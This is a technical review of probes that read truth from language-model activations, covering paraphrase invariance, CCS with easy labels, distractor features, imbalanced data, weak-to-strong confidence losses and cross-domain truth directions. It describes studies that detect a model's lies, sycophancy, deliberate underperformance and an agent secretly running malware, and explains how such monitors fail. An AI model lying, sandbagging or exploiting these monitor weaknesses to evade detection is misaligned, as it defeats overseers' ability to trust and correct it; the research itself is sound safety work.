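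In some cases, activations may barely vary with wording. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured this by writing each answer in five forms, including the original and versions beginning with "The answer is:" or "Simply put,". In the directions that separate correct answers from incorrect ones, the variance between forms of one answer was 242.80, compared with 4,223.64 between correct and incorrect answers, so wording accounted for 5.4% of the total. A probe trained on the original answers had an AUROC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions. A penalty on such small variation would have little to correct, although adding a stock phrase is a very mild paraphrase.

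Larger changes to statements can make true and false ones harder to separate, even for probes trained on the changed text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements by adding typos, reversing the usual word order, negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered dataset, so a low score could not come simply from applying an old probe to unfamiliar text. On a set of simple statements, linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 before the alterations, but it fell as the text became less probable under the model. AUROC also fell for neural-network probes, for a method that used the model's own output, and across the other models and datasets they tested.

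If the signal weakens in unusual text, a penalty on the probe can't restore it. Paraphrase invariance could at most steer the probe towards whatever part of the signal survives. These results don't rule out that it helps on ordinary paraphrases, which change a statement much less than translation or typos do.

The VINC-S team thought paraphrase invariance was worth revisiting, even though Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had found no benefit from a similar loss when fine-tuning language models on a weaker model's labels. The team thought it might work better in future, more capable models, which would be more likely to treat rewordings alike. Haller and colleagues' results do not support this hope so far. They compared Llama models of different sizes and found that larger models may lose the distinction between true and false faster as the text becomes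 less familiar.

### Limits of the experiment

The team pointed out that the probes read the quirky models' activations at a position that fine-tuning had not covered. Fine-tuning taught the models to produce an answer at the end of the prompt, but the contrast pairs add an answer after that point, where the probes read. This may not be a serious problem, since probes on contrast pairs did best in Mallen and colleagues' main test on the same benchmark. But it could hide differences that would appear in a model trained on such inputs.

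The figure of 0.648 is also somewhat inflated, because the setting behind it was chosen by comparing scores on Bob's hard questions. A user without those answers would not know to include variance and leave out negative covariance. This makes the comparison with difference in means uneven, since that probe had no weights to choose. All the settings of this kind did about equally well, so 0.648 is unlikely to be a lucky result, but even a small bias could erase an advantage of 0.018.

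The team trained the probes only on Alice's easy questions. The variance, invariance and covariance terms need no labels, so in principle the team could have applied them to Bob's hard questions too. In this experiment, the terms could affect only what a probe learned from easy questions.

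## Adding unlabelled hard questions to the training

A probe can also train on the hard questions, using labels for the easy questions and a label-free loss for the hard ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this combination in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, with CCS as the label-free loss. The combination did not work reliably, and in one test a probe trained only on easy questions did much better.

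### A separate loss for each set

Semi-supervised learning trains on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled examples. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) describes a standard method that adds an ordinary label loss to a penalty for changes in the model's prediction when an unlabelled example is slightly altered. The earlier formula for adding the CCS loss to a probe's label loss has the same form, but here the unlabelled pairs come from the hard set.

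In ordinary semi-supervised learning, the unlabelled examples are usually similar to the labelled ones but more numerous. Here, the unlabelled questions are harder than the labelled ones and often cover different subjects.

Each loss is meant to make up for a weakness in the other. A probe trained only on easy questions may use a feature that means little on the hard ones, and the label-free loss should favour features that are prominent there. But many prominent features have nothing to do with truth, and Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property can satisfy the CCS loss. The labels are supposed to exclude features unrelated to truth.

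They can do this directly only for features that vary within the easy set. Suppose the easy set is number comparisons and the hard set is maths problems that quote a professor who is right half the time. The truth activation t is ±1 in both sets. The professor activation is ±2 on the maths problems and 0 on the number comparisons, which quote nobody. A probe has weight a on truth and c on the professor, with a² + c² = 1.

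| Weights (a, c) | Label loss, easy set | CCS loss, hard set | Total at strength 1 | Total at strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.313 | 0.072 | 0.385 | 0.675 |
| (0.5, 0.87) | 0.474 | 0.030 | 0.504 | 0.625 |

The probe with weights (0.5, 0.87) agrees with the professor on every maths problem, so it is right half the time. It still ranks the number comparisons perfectly. Its loss on the labels is higher only because its weight on the professor leaves less for truth, and once the strength exceeds about 3.8, it has the lower total loss.

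### How Canavan and colleagues built their probes

The easy set in the experiments consisted of statements about which of two numbers is larger. Adding other labelled datasets made little difference in preliminary tests. The hard tasks included judging solutions to school maths problems, checking political claims and spotting malicious computer commands. The models were the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, without the extra training that turns a model into an assistant.

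All the probes used contrast pairs, with the average "Yes" and "No" vectors subtracted. The combined probe minimised a weighted sum of the label loss on number comparisons and the CCS loss on the hard task. Canavan and colleagues compared it with a probe trained only on the number comparisons, CCS alone, the principal-component method and a supervised probe trained on the hard task's own labels. They also tested several ways of prompting the model for an answer.

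Another way to combine the two sets is to collect many candidate probes and let the easy labels decide how much each one counts. Canavan and colleagues took 128 or 256 candidates, either random directions or the leading principal components of the hard-task activations. They then added up the candidates' scores with weights that depend on each candidate's AUROC on the easy set:

weight of probe i = exp(AUROCᵢ / 0.1) / Σⱼ exp(AUROCⱼ / 0.1)

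Three probes with AUROCs of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 would get 87%, 12% and 2% of the weight. The best probe has less influence in a larger ensemble. If one of 128 probes scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.5, that probe gets about 30%. The weighting also can't distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks human belief if both have an AUROC of 1 on the easy set.

A second kind of ensemble used no labels. It added the candidates one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples. This stops the candidates from cancelling each other out, but it favours whatever most of them detect.

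The experimenters made two choices using answers that a real user would not have. They probed the layer where CCS did best on the unmodified maths problems, and they chose the sign of each fully unsupervised probe by its AUROC. Both choices favour CCS over the easy-only probe, which takes its sign from the number comparisons.

### Features more salient than truth

In the first stress test, each prompt contained a maths problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the model had to judge which was better. Canavan and colleagues added a distracting feature to one solution chosen at random, so the feature carried no information about which was correct.

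| Added feature | Typical change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor is said to agree with the solution's answer | Most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Most methods stayed within 5 points |
| Past or future tense instead of present | Most methods stayed within 2 points |

They suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it is the most salient of the three. They also tried cluster normalisation, which aims to remove such distractions, with CCS and the principal-component method on the professor's opinion. It did not appreciably improve on ordinary normalisation.

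The LIAR dataset labels each political claim for factual correctness and for political leaning, which is a naturally occurring distractor. The two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a claim was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than correctness. When the prompt asked whether the claim was factually correct, this was still true of every method except ensembles of principal components. The combined probe therefore failed in the same way as CCS and the easy-only probe.

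The ensembles lost this advantage on a set of comments from news sites. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, every probing method's answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the labels for sexually explicit content. Only a prompting method that fed the model's own earlier answers back to it as worked examples avoided this.

Number comparisons have no political leaning and contain no toxic remarks, so training on their labels does not directly penalize a probe for using either feature. A more varied set of easy questions might work better if it included cases where the distractor and the truth disagree, but its designer would need to know in advance which distractors to include.

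### Training sets with few malicious examples

Someone looking for rare misconduct will have mostly innocent examples. This is a problem for CCS, because of the normalisation step. Let q be the share of claims in the training set that are correct, and suppose that the truth activation is 1 for true inputs and −1 for false ones. Among the "Yes" inputs, its average is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. Subtracting this average leaves a variance of

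1 − (2q − 1)² = 4q(1 − q)

The variance is 1 when half the claims are correct, 0.04 when 99% are, and 0 when all are. CCS favours directions in which the activations vary a lot, so when 99% of the claims are correct, almost any other feature can be more prominent than truth.

This argument applies equally to a training set in which every claim is wrong. On maths problems, CCS and the principal-component method did much worse when trained on only correct solutions than on a balanced set, as expected. But training on only incorrect solutions worked as well as training on a balanced set, or better, which surprised Canavan and colleagues.

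A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands. Some came from an AI agent doing an assigned task, and others from an agent that secretly downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of the training set. The table gives the AUROC for ranking safe sequences above malicious ones when at least 99% of the training set was safe.

| Model | Easy-only probe | Combined probe |
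|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.87 | At most 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | At most 0.75 |

On the larger model, adding the CCS loss on the commands lowered the AUROC by at least 0.12. The easy-only probe, trained on number comparisons, reached 0.87. The imbalance did not affect it because it was not trained on the commands. On the smaller model, any gain from the combination was at most 0.08. CCS reached 0.75 there with a balanced training set, so balanced unlabelled commands can be more useful than easy labels.

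Even with balanced data, the label-free methods did poorly on this task. In a post about the study, Canavan and colleagues attribute this to salient features such as answer length. A probe could also get some of its score by detecting a weaker model's style, because that model wrote at least one of the ten steps in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

They suggest estimating the labels with a rough classifier and resampling the training set to balance it. They did not test this, and they note that a salient feature or questions without clear answers could mislead the classifier.

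### Confidence on questions without answers

A probe is more useful if its score shows when the model has no answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good probe would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and middling scores to opinions. To measure this, let G be the scores on maths and P the scores on politics, with averages μ_G and μ_P:

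relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

The denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of the two sets. Suppose the maths scores are +1 for correct solutions and −1 for the same number of incorrect ones:

| Scores on political opinions | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half 0.5, half −0.5 | 80% |
| Half 1, half −1 | 50% |
| All 2 | 33% |

Every method that lacked labels for the hard task, including the combined probe, had a relative confidence below 60% on Llama-3.1-70B. If the two averages are equal, a value below 60% means the scores on opinions were spread more than 80% as widely as those on maths. Some of these methods still had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths solutions, so a test on maths alone would have missed the problem.

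CCS failed by learning to separate maths from politics (the last row of the table), and the repeated-prompting method failed by classifying all the liberal answers as correct. A supervised probe did well when its training labels included a target of 0.5 for opinions, so the activations contained the information needed to treat the two kinds of statement differently.

A probe should set both probabilities to 0.5 for a question with no answer, but the CCS loss discourages this. Among pairs of probabilities that sum to one, the loss's confidence term is highest, at 0.25, when both are 0.5. Adding unanswerable questions to the unlabelled set therefore rewards the probe for finding some way to divide them. The mixture was artificial, though, and the subjects differed so much that a method could easily separate them.

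### The auxiliary confidence loss

A related idea had given much better results when researchers trained the whole model instead of a probe. In their 2023 work on weak-to-strong generalisation, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. The small model stands in for a human supervisor who makes mistakes. Unlike in the setting above, every training question has a label, but some labels are wrong.

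If the large model simply learns to predict these labels, it may copy the mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards it for being confident in its own answers:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

CE is the cross-entropy loss, f is the large model's probability that the answer is "true", and f_w is the small model's. f̂ is 1 if f is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold is set so that half of each batch counts as true, which assumes balanced data. Over the first 20% of training, the weight α rises from 0 to its maximum, which is 0.75 for the largest models and 0.5 for the others.

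The formula is equivalent to training on a single target, (1 − α)f_w + αf̂. Suppose the small model gives a statement a probability of 0.2 and the large model's probability is above its threshold, so f̂ is 1. The target is 0.2 at the start of training, when α is 0, and rises to 0.6 at α = 0.5 and 0.8 at α = 0.75. The large model can therefore keep an answer that differs from the small model's.

Burns and colleagues measured how much this closed the accuracy gap between the small model and a large model trained on correct labels. On 22 language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest model, the median share of the gap closed rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. According to OpenAI's summary, GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

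The loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning when the large model was not much larger than its supervisor, and it did not help on every dataset. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) tried it with α = 0.2 on the much smaller GPT-2 models and found only a slight improvement.

The 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues included preliminary tests with linear probes. Simpler confidence losses, which reward probabilities far from 0.5, helped in these tests, though the paper gives no figures. These losses did badly when one class was much more common than the other, which fits the later results on malicious commands. The team also tried a paraphrase loss, for which the large model reworded the inputs itself, and stronger weight penalties, but neither improved the results significantly.

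Fine-tuning on imperfect labels can also make a concept easier for a probe to read. In the same study, linear probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% after the model had been fine-tuned on the small model's labels. Fine-tuning the model on correct labels gave 82%. A designer could therefore fine-tune first and probe afterwards, but the probe in this test still needed correct labels.

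The confidence term helps only if the large model is more confident in the truth than in its supervisor's mistakes. In these experiments, larger models tended to copy fewer of the small model's errors. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human errors, because a model trained on human text has had a lot of practice predicting what people will say. In that case, the confidence term could strengthen a human simulator instead.

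### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dispense with labels altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels that the model itself finds coherent, and then fine-tunes the model on them. It scores a labelled dataset D as

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

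The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how well the model can guess each label yᵢ for input xᵢ after seeing all the other examples in its prompt. It is high when the labels follow one concept that the model recognises. Giving every example the same label would also make the labels predictable, so the second part penalises contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct.

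The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes if the score falls, so that it doesn't get stuck. The table compares the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models after training on different labels.

| Task | Benchmark or human labels | ICM labels |
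|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% |

The labels in the first three rows are the benchmarks' correct answers, while those for helpfulness came from a single human annotator per example. Of these tasks, guessing gender comes closest to a question that is hard for people but not for the model, since human annotators scored only 60%. ICM also did much better than CCS probes on three of the benchmarks, although this compares a fine-tuned or prompted model with a linear probe.

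ICM can find only concepts that are already salient to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model does not associate mentioning the sun with a poem being good.

Later work suggests that the benchmarks were easy to do well on. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues showed the model a few examples with random labels. This alone recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. Feeding the model's predictions back as examples, while removing contradictions, recovered 83% to 100%. They also found that the contradiction check for TruthfulQA used the correct answers to decide which responses had to share a label, so a confident prediction for one response could determine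 the labels of the others.

The idea behind ICM also worked for probes in a small test with Llama-2-13B, described in an online comment on the research. The test searched for consistent labels that a linear probe could predict well in cross-validation, where the probe trains on some of the labels and predicts the rest. With 100 unlabelled training examples, this method did about as well as a supervised probe on most datasets, though it failed on one about news topics. The test used the correct answers to choose the probe's sign.

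Shrivastava and colleagues then compared this probe with CCS and found that they performed about equally well, often close to the supervised ceiling. They attribute this to both methods looking for a direction that splits the examples into two widely separated groups. Labels that follow such a split are easy for a probe to predict, and the same split lets CCS assign confident probabilities. The method therefore shares the main weakness of CCS, which is that the widest split may follow the professor's opinion. The datasets in this comparison had no known distractor more salient than truth.

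### Choosing the strength without hard-set answers

A user of any of these methods has to decide which label-free term to add and how much weight to give it. The user can't choose the weight by comparing losses. As the weight increases, the best probe's label loss rises or stays the same, while its label-free loss falls or stays the same. Choosing by label loss therefore always favours a weight of zero, and choosing by label-free loss always favours the largest weight considered.

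AUROC on held-out easy questions is no better a guide to choosing the strength. In the professor example, a strength of 1 gives a probe that follows the truth and a strength of 5 gives one that follows the professor, but both have an AUROC of 1 on number comparisons. Running CCS repeatedly also means choosing which run to use. Schouten and Bloem fitted it from 30 random starts and found that it did not reliably reach a good solution on every dataset.

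In their 2023 experiments, Burns and colleagues recovered 10 percentage points more of the performance gap on language tasks when they used correct test labels, rather than the small model's labels, to decide when to stop fine-tuning. They call this "cheating", because a real user would not have the correct labels. With the confidence loss and a large difference in size between the models, the advantage was only about 5 points, so a good regularisation term can make the choice of labels matter less.

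The risk can be large with ICM. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on the helpfulness task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have given a good result, but finding the peak required the correct labels. Wen and colleagues set α without any labels. They started at 50 and lowered it to 20 or 30 if the search rejected too many changes. Lowering α makes the search faster but does not test whether the labels are right.

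The remaining option is to choose the term and its strength on a substitute task with known answers, and assume that the choice transfers too. The results on computer commands show how this could go wrong. A user who experimented with the 8B model and balanced data would prefer CCS, which scored 0.75, to the easy-only probe, which scored 0.67. But on the 70B model with almost no malicious examples, CCS scored at most 0.75, while the easy-only probe scored 0.87. The user would know which model they were probing, but not how many of the unlabelled commands were malicious.

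Burns and colleagues list estimating a method's error without labels as an open problem. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on datasets that contain the difficulties expected in use, since results on standard benchmarks are likely to be too optimistic. Their example is looking for AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice, where a method's failure could stay hidden until it did serious harm. A probe's high confidence would not be reassuring either, since the wrong probe can be the more confident one. On the maths problems in the professor example, the probe that follows the professor gives scores between 1.2 and 2.2 in size, while the truthful probe's scores are always 1 or −1.

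## Whether one direction of truth exists, and training across several domains to find it

If no single direction in the activations separates true from false on both the easy set and the hard set, no regularisation term can make a linear probe transfer between them. Experiments suggest that directions covering many kinds of question exist, but that training on one kind usually finds a narrower direction. Training on labelled examples from many domains helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe will work on a kind of question that nobody has labelled.

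### Existence, discovery and coverage

A domain here means questions of one kind, whether they share a subject, a format or a type of falsehood. A domain-general truth direction is a single vector w for which the score w·x tends to be higher for true examples than for false ones in every domain. People who disagree about such directions are often discussing different claims:

- Existence: some direction separates true from false in all the domains considered.
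- Discovery: a probe trained on one domain finds that direction.
- Coverage: the direction also works on kinds of question that nobody has tested.

If a probe trained on one domain does poorly on another, that is evidence that training didn't find a general truth direction, though one could still exist. Good results on every tested domain support the idea that such a direction exists, but don't show that it works on untested domains.

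The existence of one direction that works across several domains also doesn't show that the model has a shared representation of truth. Suppose a model encodes truth about cities in one activation, about sums in another and about films in a third, and each activation is zero outside its own domain. A probe that adds these activations together would rank true answers above false ones perfectly in all three domains. On questions about chemistry, which use a fourth activation, its AUROC would be 0.5. Only testing the probe on domains left out of its training can distinguish such a sum from a shared feature.

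### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann reported the best-known failure to find a direction of truth. They tested the kind of classifier that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on true and false statements, and it failed on negated versions of the same statements. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* recounts that Marks and Tegmark took this as a sign that such probes may detect "other features that correlate with truth on their training data".

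Poulis and colleagues found that the rankings of negated statements were reversed in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, but not in the middle layers. To explain this, they measured two directions that Bürger and colleagues had described in 2024. True plain statements and true negated statements fall on the same side along the general direction, but on opposite sides along the polarity direction.

A short calculation shows why the balance between the two matters. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. If the two directions are perpendicular, the activations along them are

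general: g·τ

polarity: q·τ·p

where g and q are the strengths of the two signals. A difference-in-means probe trained only on plain statements has weights proportional to g and q, so its score on a negated statement is proportional to (g² − q²)·τ. It follows the truth only if g is larger than q.

Poulis and colleagues report the share of truth-related variance that each direction explains, which is proportional to g² or q². At layer 7, the general direction explained about 0.1 and the polarity direction about 0.38, so the calculation predicts a reversed ranking. At layer 12 both explained about 0.33, and in later layers the general direction explained the larger share. Their probes used logistic regression, so the calculation is only approximate, but it roughly matches where the probes failed and recovered.

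Training on labelled negations would fix this without any penalty. In an even mixture of plain and negated statements, the polarity signal averages to zero among the true examples and among the false ones, so it does not contribute to a difference-in-means probe.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the model matters more than the probe. They trained four simple kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success and probed only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B, that layer was 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. The choice of layer may therefore explain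 some of the failures.

When Haller and colleagues trained new neural-network probes on negated statements, negation did not reduce AUROC, so the activations did separate true negated statements from false ones. This is compatible with Bao and colleagues' results, because a model can encode the truth of negated statements clearly but in a different direction.

### Changes of topic, format and task

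A probe can still work when only the topic changes. *Rift* (2026) describes probes that distinguish a small model's lies from its honest answers about geography, science and history. Probes trained on one topic and tested on another had an AUROC of 1.000 in all six combinations. But the lies had a similar structure in every topic, and *Rift* warns that the probes may have learned that structure instead of anything specific to deception.

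Bao and colleagues also changed the format between training and testing. They trained probes on simple statements, then applied them to Llama-3.1-8B's answers to general-knowledge questions and to multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The probes transferred to both. On the multiple-choice questions, they generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on questions from the same set, so simple, clean examples can be better training data than examples that resemble the test.

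The practical benefit was modest. Of the general-knowledge answers sampled from the model, 55.29% were correct. A probe accepted 80.26% of the answers, and 64.06% of those it accepted were correct. It therefore accepted about 93% of the correct answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones.

Detectors trained on a model's mistakes in one task often work less well on other tasks. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.783 within six domains and 0.563 between them. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), both linear probes and more elaborate detectors were close to random outside their training data. Detectors can also do poorly on the kind of data they were trained on. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), a standard neural-network probe had unimpressive accuracy on sentences generated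 by a language model, even though it was trained on such sentences.

The prompt can change how well a probe transfers. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with prompts that first asked the model to judge whether a statement was correct. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly to simple facts when the statements were bare, but had an average AUROC of 0.96 when the prompts asked for a judgement. Probes trained on bare statements did not transfer reliably to prompts that asked for a judgement, so a designer would need to use the same instruction for the easy and hard sets.

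Very unfamiliar wording causes a problem that choosing a different direction probably can't solve. When Haller and colleagues retrained probes on altered text, AUROC still fell as the text became less probable under the model. The standardised slope was −0.43 for simple true-or-false statements and −1.76 for exam questions, and it was about as steep for the exam questions that the model answered correctly as for all of them. If a probe trained on the altered text can't separate true from false, a direction found elsewhere is unlikely to do so.

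### Truth directions of different generality

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues argue that models contain truth directions that range in how general they are. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They wrote true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. They also built two sets of lies.

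For the sycophancy set, the model first answers science and maths questions without context. It then gets each question again with a note from a user who claims expertise and prefers a certain answer. Switching to the user's answer counts as a lie, and keeping the original answer counts as honest.

In the expectation-inverted set, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A true statement violates that request, so it is labeled a lie.

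| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one set | The same set | Above 0.95 |
| One of the five types of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | About 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five types of truth | About 0.28 |

Probes trained on one of the five types also transferred well to the other four. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, about as well as the best separate probes. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it.

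The figure of 0.28 depends partly on the labels. If the expectation-inverted set had labeled true statements as true, the same probe would have scored about 0.72. The labels also mean that the jointly trained probe can't be detecting literal truth, because it has to score false statements above true ones when the prompt asks for falsehoods. It may be detecting whether a statement fits what the prompt calls for, which is the ambiguity that Jayabahu studied.

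Joint training also doesn't test coverage, because the probe had labelled examples from every domain. Its direction could be a sum of narrower ones, as in the example of cities, sums and films. Ying and colleagues suggest this to explain the results of an experiment in which they added truth directions to a smaller model's activations. On average, directions specific to one domain slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while the general direction slightly reduced it.

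Ordinary chat training seems to make a general direction of truth harder to find. Probes trained on four of the types of truth, leaving out ethics, had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model.

Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly from the geometry of the probes. For probes with weights w_A and w_B, and test activations with covariance matrix Σ, they calculated

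similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

The correlation between two probes' scores on the test examples explained 98% of the variance in AUROC between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between their weights. If one probe is nearly perfect on its own domain, any other probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores there must also do well. The measure is useful for analysing known domains, but calculating it for the hard set would require a probe already trained on that set's labels.

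### Getting more from a single domain

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, show more directly that training can miss a suitable direction even when one exists. They trained a logistic regression probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on other kinds of deception, including lying about insider trading and deliberately underperforming. They then restricted the probe to a few principal components of the role-play activations, which they chose using labelled examples from the test domain. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data.

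| Probe | Report on insider trading | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen with test-domain labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |

Using the test labels to choose 8 to 15 components brought the probe's performance close to that of a probe trained on the test domain itself. But the best components differed between test domains, so this doesn't show that one direction works for all of them.

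The method in the last row uses no examples from the test domain. A language model read the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on each of 100 components, described what the component seemed to represent, and rated how well it would generalise. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components with the top rating. This closed 78% of the gap on insider trading but only 25% on deliberate underperformance. Selecting the components with the largest variance instead did much worse on both. The results come from a single model, layer and training set.

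Balancing the labels within one domain can also remove some shortcuts. Bhandari and colleagues trained neural-network probes to judge whether an added "True" or "False" was accurate. Long and short answers were each paired equally often with an accurate and an inaccurate word, so answer length could not help the probes. Compared with a conventional probe for right and wrong answers, these probes had a higher AUROC on unfamiliar datasets in five of six tests, by 0.016 to 0.111, and a lower one in the other, by 0.012. The conventional probe did better on held-out questions from the training dataset in two of the three models, which would be expected if it had learned shortcuts. But the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

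When the probe on Gemma-2-2B was limited to the 64 directions in which the training activations varied most, it kept 85% of its above-chance AUROC on the training dataset but only 56% on questions about obscure subjects. Penalties that favour salient features could therefore discard information that matters mainly on harder questions.

### Training on many labelled datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the main test of diverse training data in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks and set aside three of the tasks (short answers, summaries and sentence completion) for testing. The table shows average accuracy on the eight test datasets for Llama-2-7B-chat, where guessing gives 50%.

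| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from the other 14 tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The above, plus other datasets from the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| All datasets, including the test dataset | 79.1% | 71.6% |

Training a logistic regression probe on 41 datasets instead of one raised its accuracy by about 15 percentage points, without any examples of the test tasks. This is evidence that the tasks share something, since a sum of unrelated directions would not help on new tasks. The probe trained on 41 datasets also beat asking the model whether each answer was right, which was 64.8% accurate. For Llama-2-13B-chat, the best probe beat asking by only 1.2 percentage points.

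Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. The datasets may share a shortcut, though, because GPT models wrote many of the wrong answers, while the right answers came from the original datasets. A probe could get part of its score by recognising GPT-written text, and this would carry over to the test tasks.

Adding only one more domain may not help much. In *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, Ha and Vo (2025) trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on the activations of two 7-billion-parameter models. Training on two datasets rather than only the better of the two changed AUROC on a new dataset by between −0.036 and +0.019. Canavan and colleagues also saw little difference when they added other labelled datasets to their number comparisons.

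### Penalties that compare domains

With labels from several domains, a designer can also penalise probes that behave differently across them. Let L_d(w) be the label loss of probe w in domain d. Ordinary training minimises the average of these losses, and three well-known alternatives add a term to that average or replace it.

Invariant risk minimisation looks for a probe whose scores need no adjustment from one domain to another. It adds the penalty

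Σ_d (∂L_d(k·w)/∂k at k = 1)²

Here k multiplies all of the probe's scores. The slope is zero in a domain if scaling the scores slightly up or down there would not reduce the loss.

Worst-group training minimises the loss in whichever domain is currently worst:

max_d L_d(w)

Erasing domain information prevents a probe from using features that reveal which domain an example comes from. For domains A and B with average activation vectors m_A and m_B, one can penalise

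[w·(m_A − m_B)]²

The penalty is zero if the probe's average score is the same in both domains. Making it extremely strong has the same effect as removing that direction from the activations.

Suppose one feature agrees with the labels only 85% of the time in both domains, because the model's knowledge is imperfect. Another feature, answer length, agrees 95% of the time in one domain and 75% in the other. The table compares a probe on each feature, with each probe scaled to minimise its average loss.

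| Feature | Average loss | Worst domain's loss | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's knowledge | 0.423 | 0.423 | 0 |
| Answer length | 0.423 | 0.596 | 0.060 |

Ordinary training doesn't favour either probe, while worst-group training and the invariance penalty both favour the one that tracks knowledge. Erasure doesn't help if each feature has the same average in both domains. It also wouldn't remove the polarity direction from balanced sets of plain and negated statements, because the true and false examples in each set cancel out.

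None of these penalties can separate truth from human belief if people are right about every labelled question. In the two-feature example, the score in every domain is (a + b)·t, where a is the weight on truth and b the weight on belief, so all three formulas depend only on a + b. Adding domains can't solve this unless some include questions that people get wrong and the designer knows they get wrong.

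A linear probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred training examples may fit every example, bringing the training loss close to zero in every domain. No domain would then stand out as worst, so these methods would also need a weight penalty or early stopping.

No published work seems to have tested invariant risk minimisation or worst-group training on truth probes. In other settings, there is limited evidence that invariant risk minimisation beats ordinary training, according to *Against All Likelihood* (2026). *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) applied the idea to training language models themselves.

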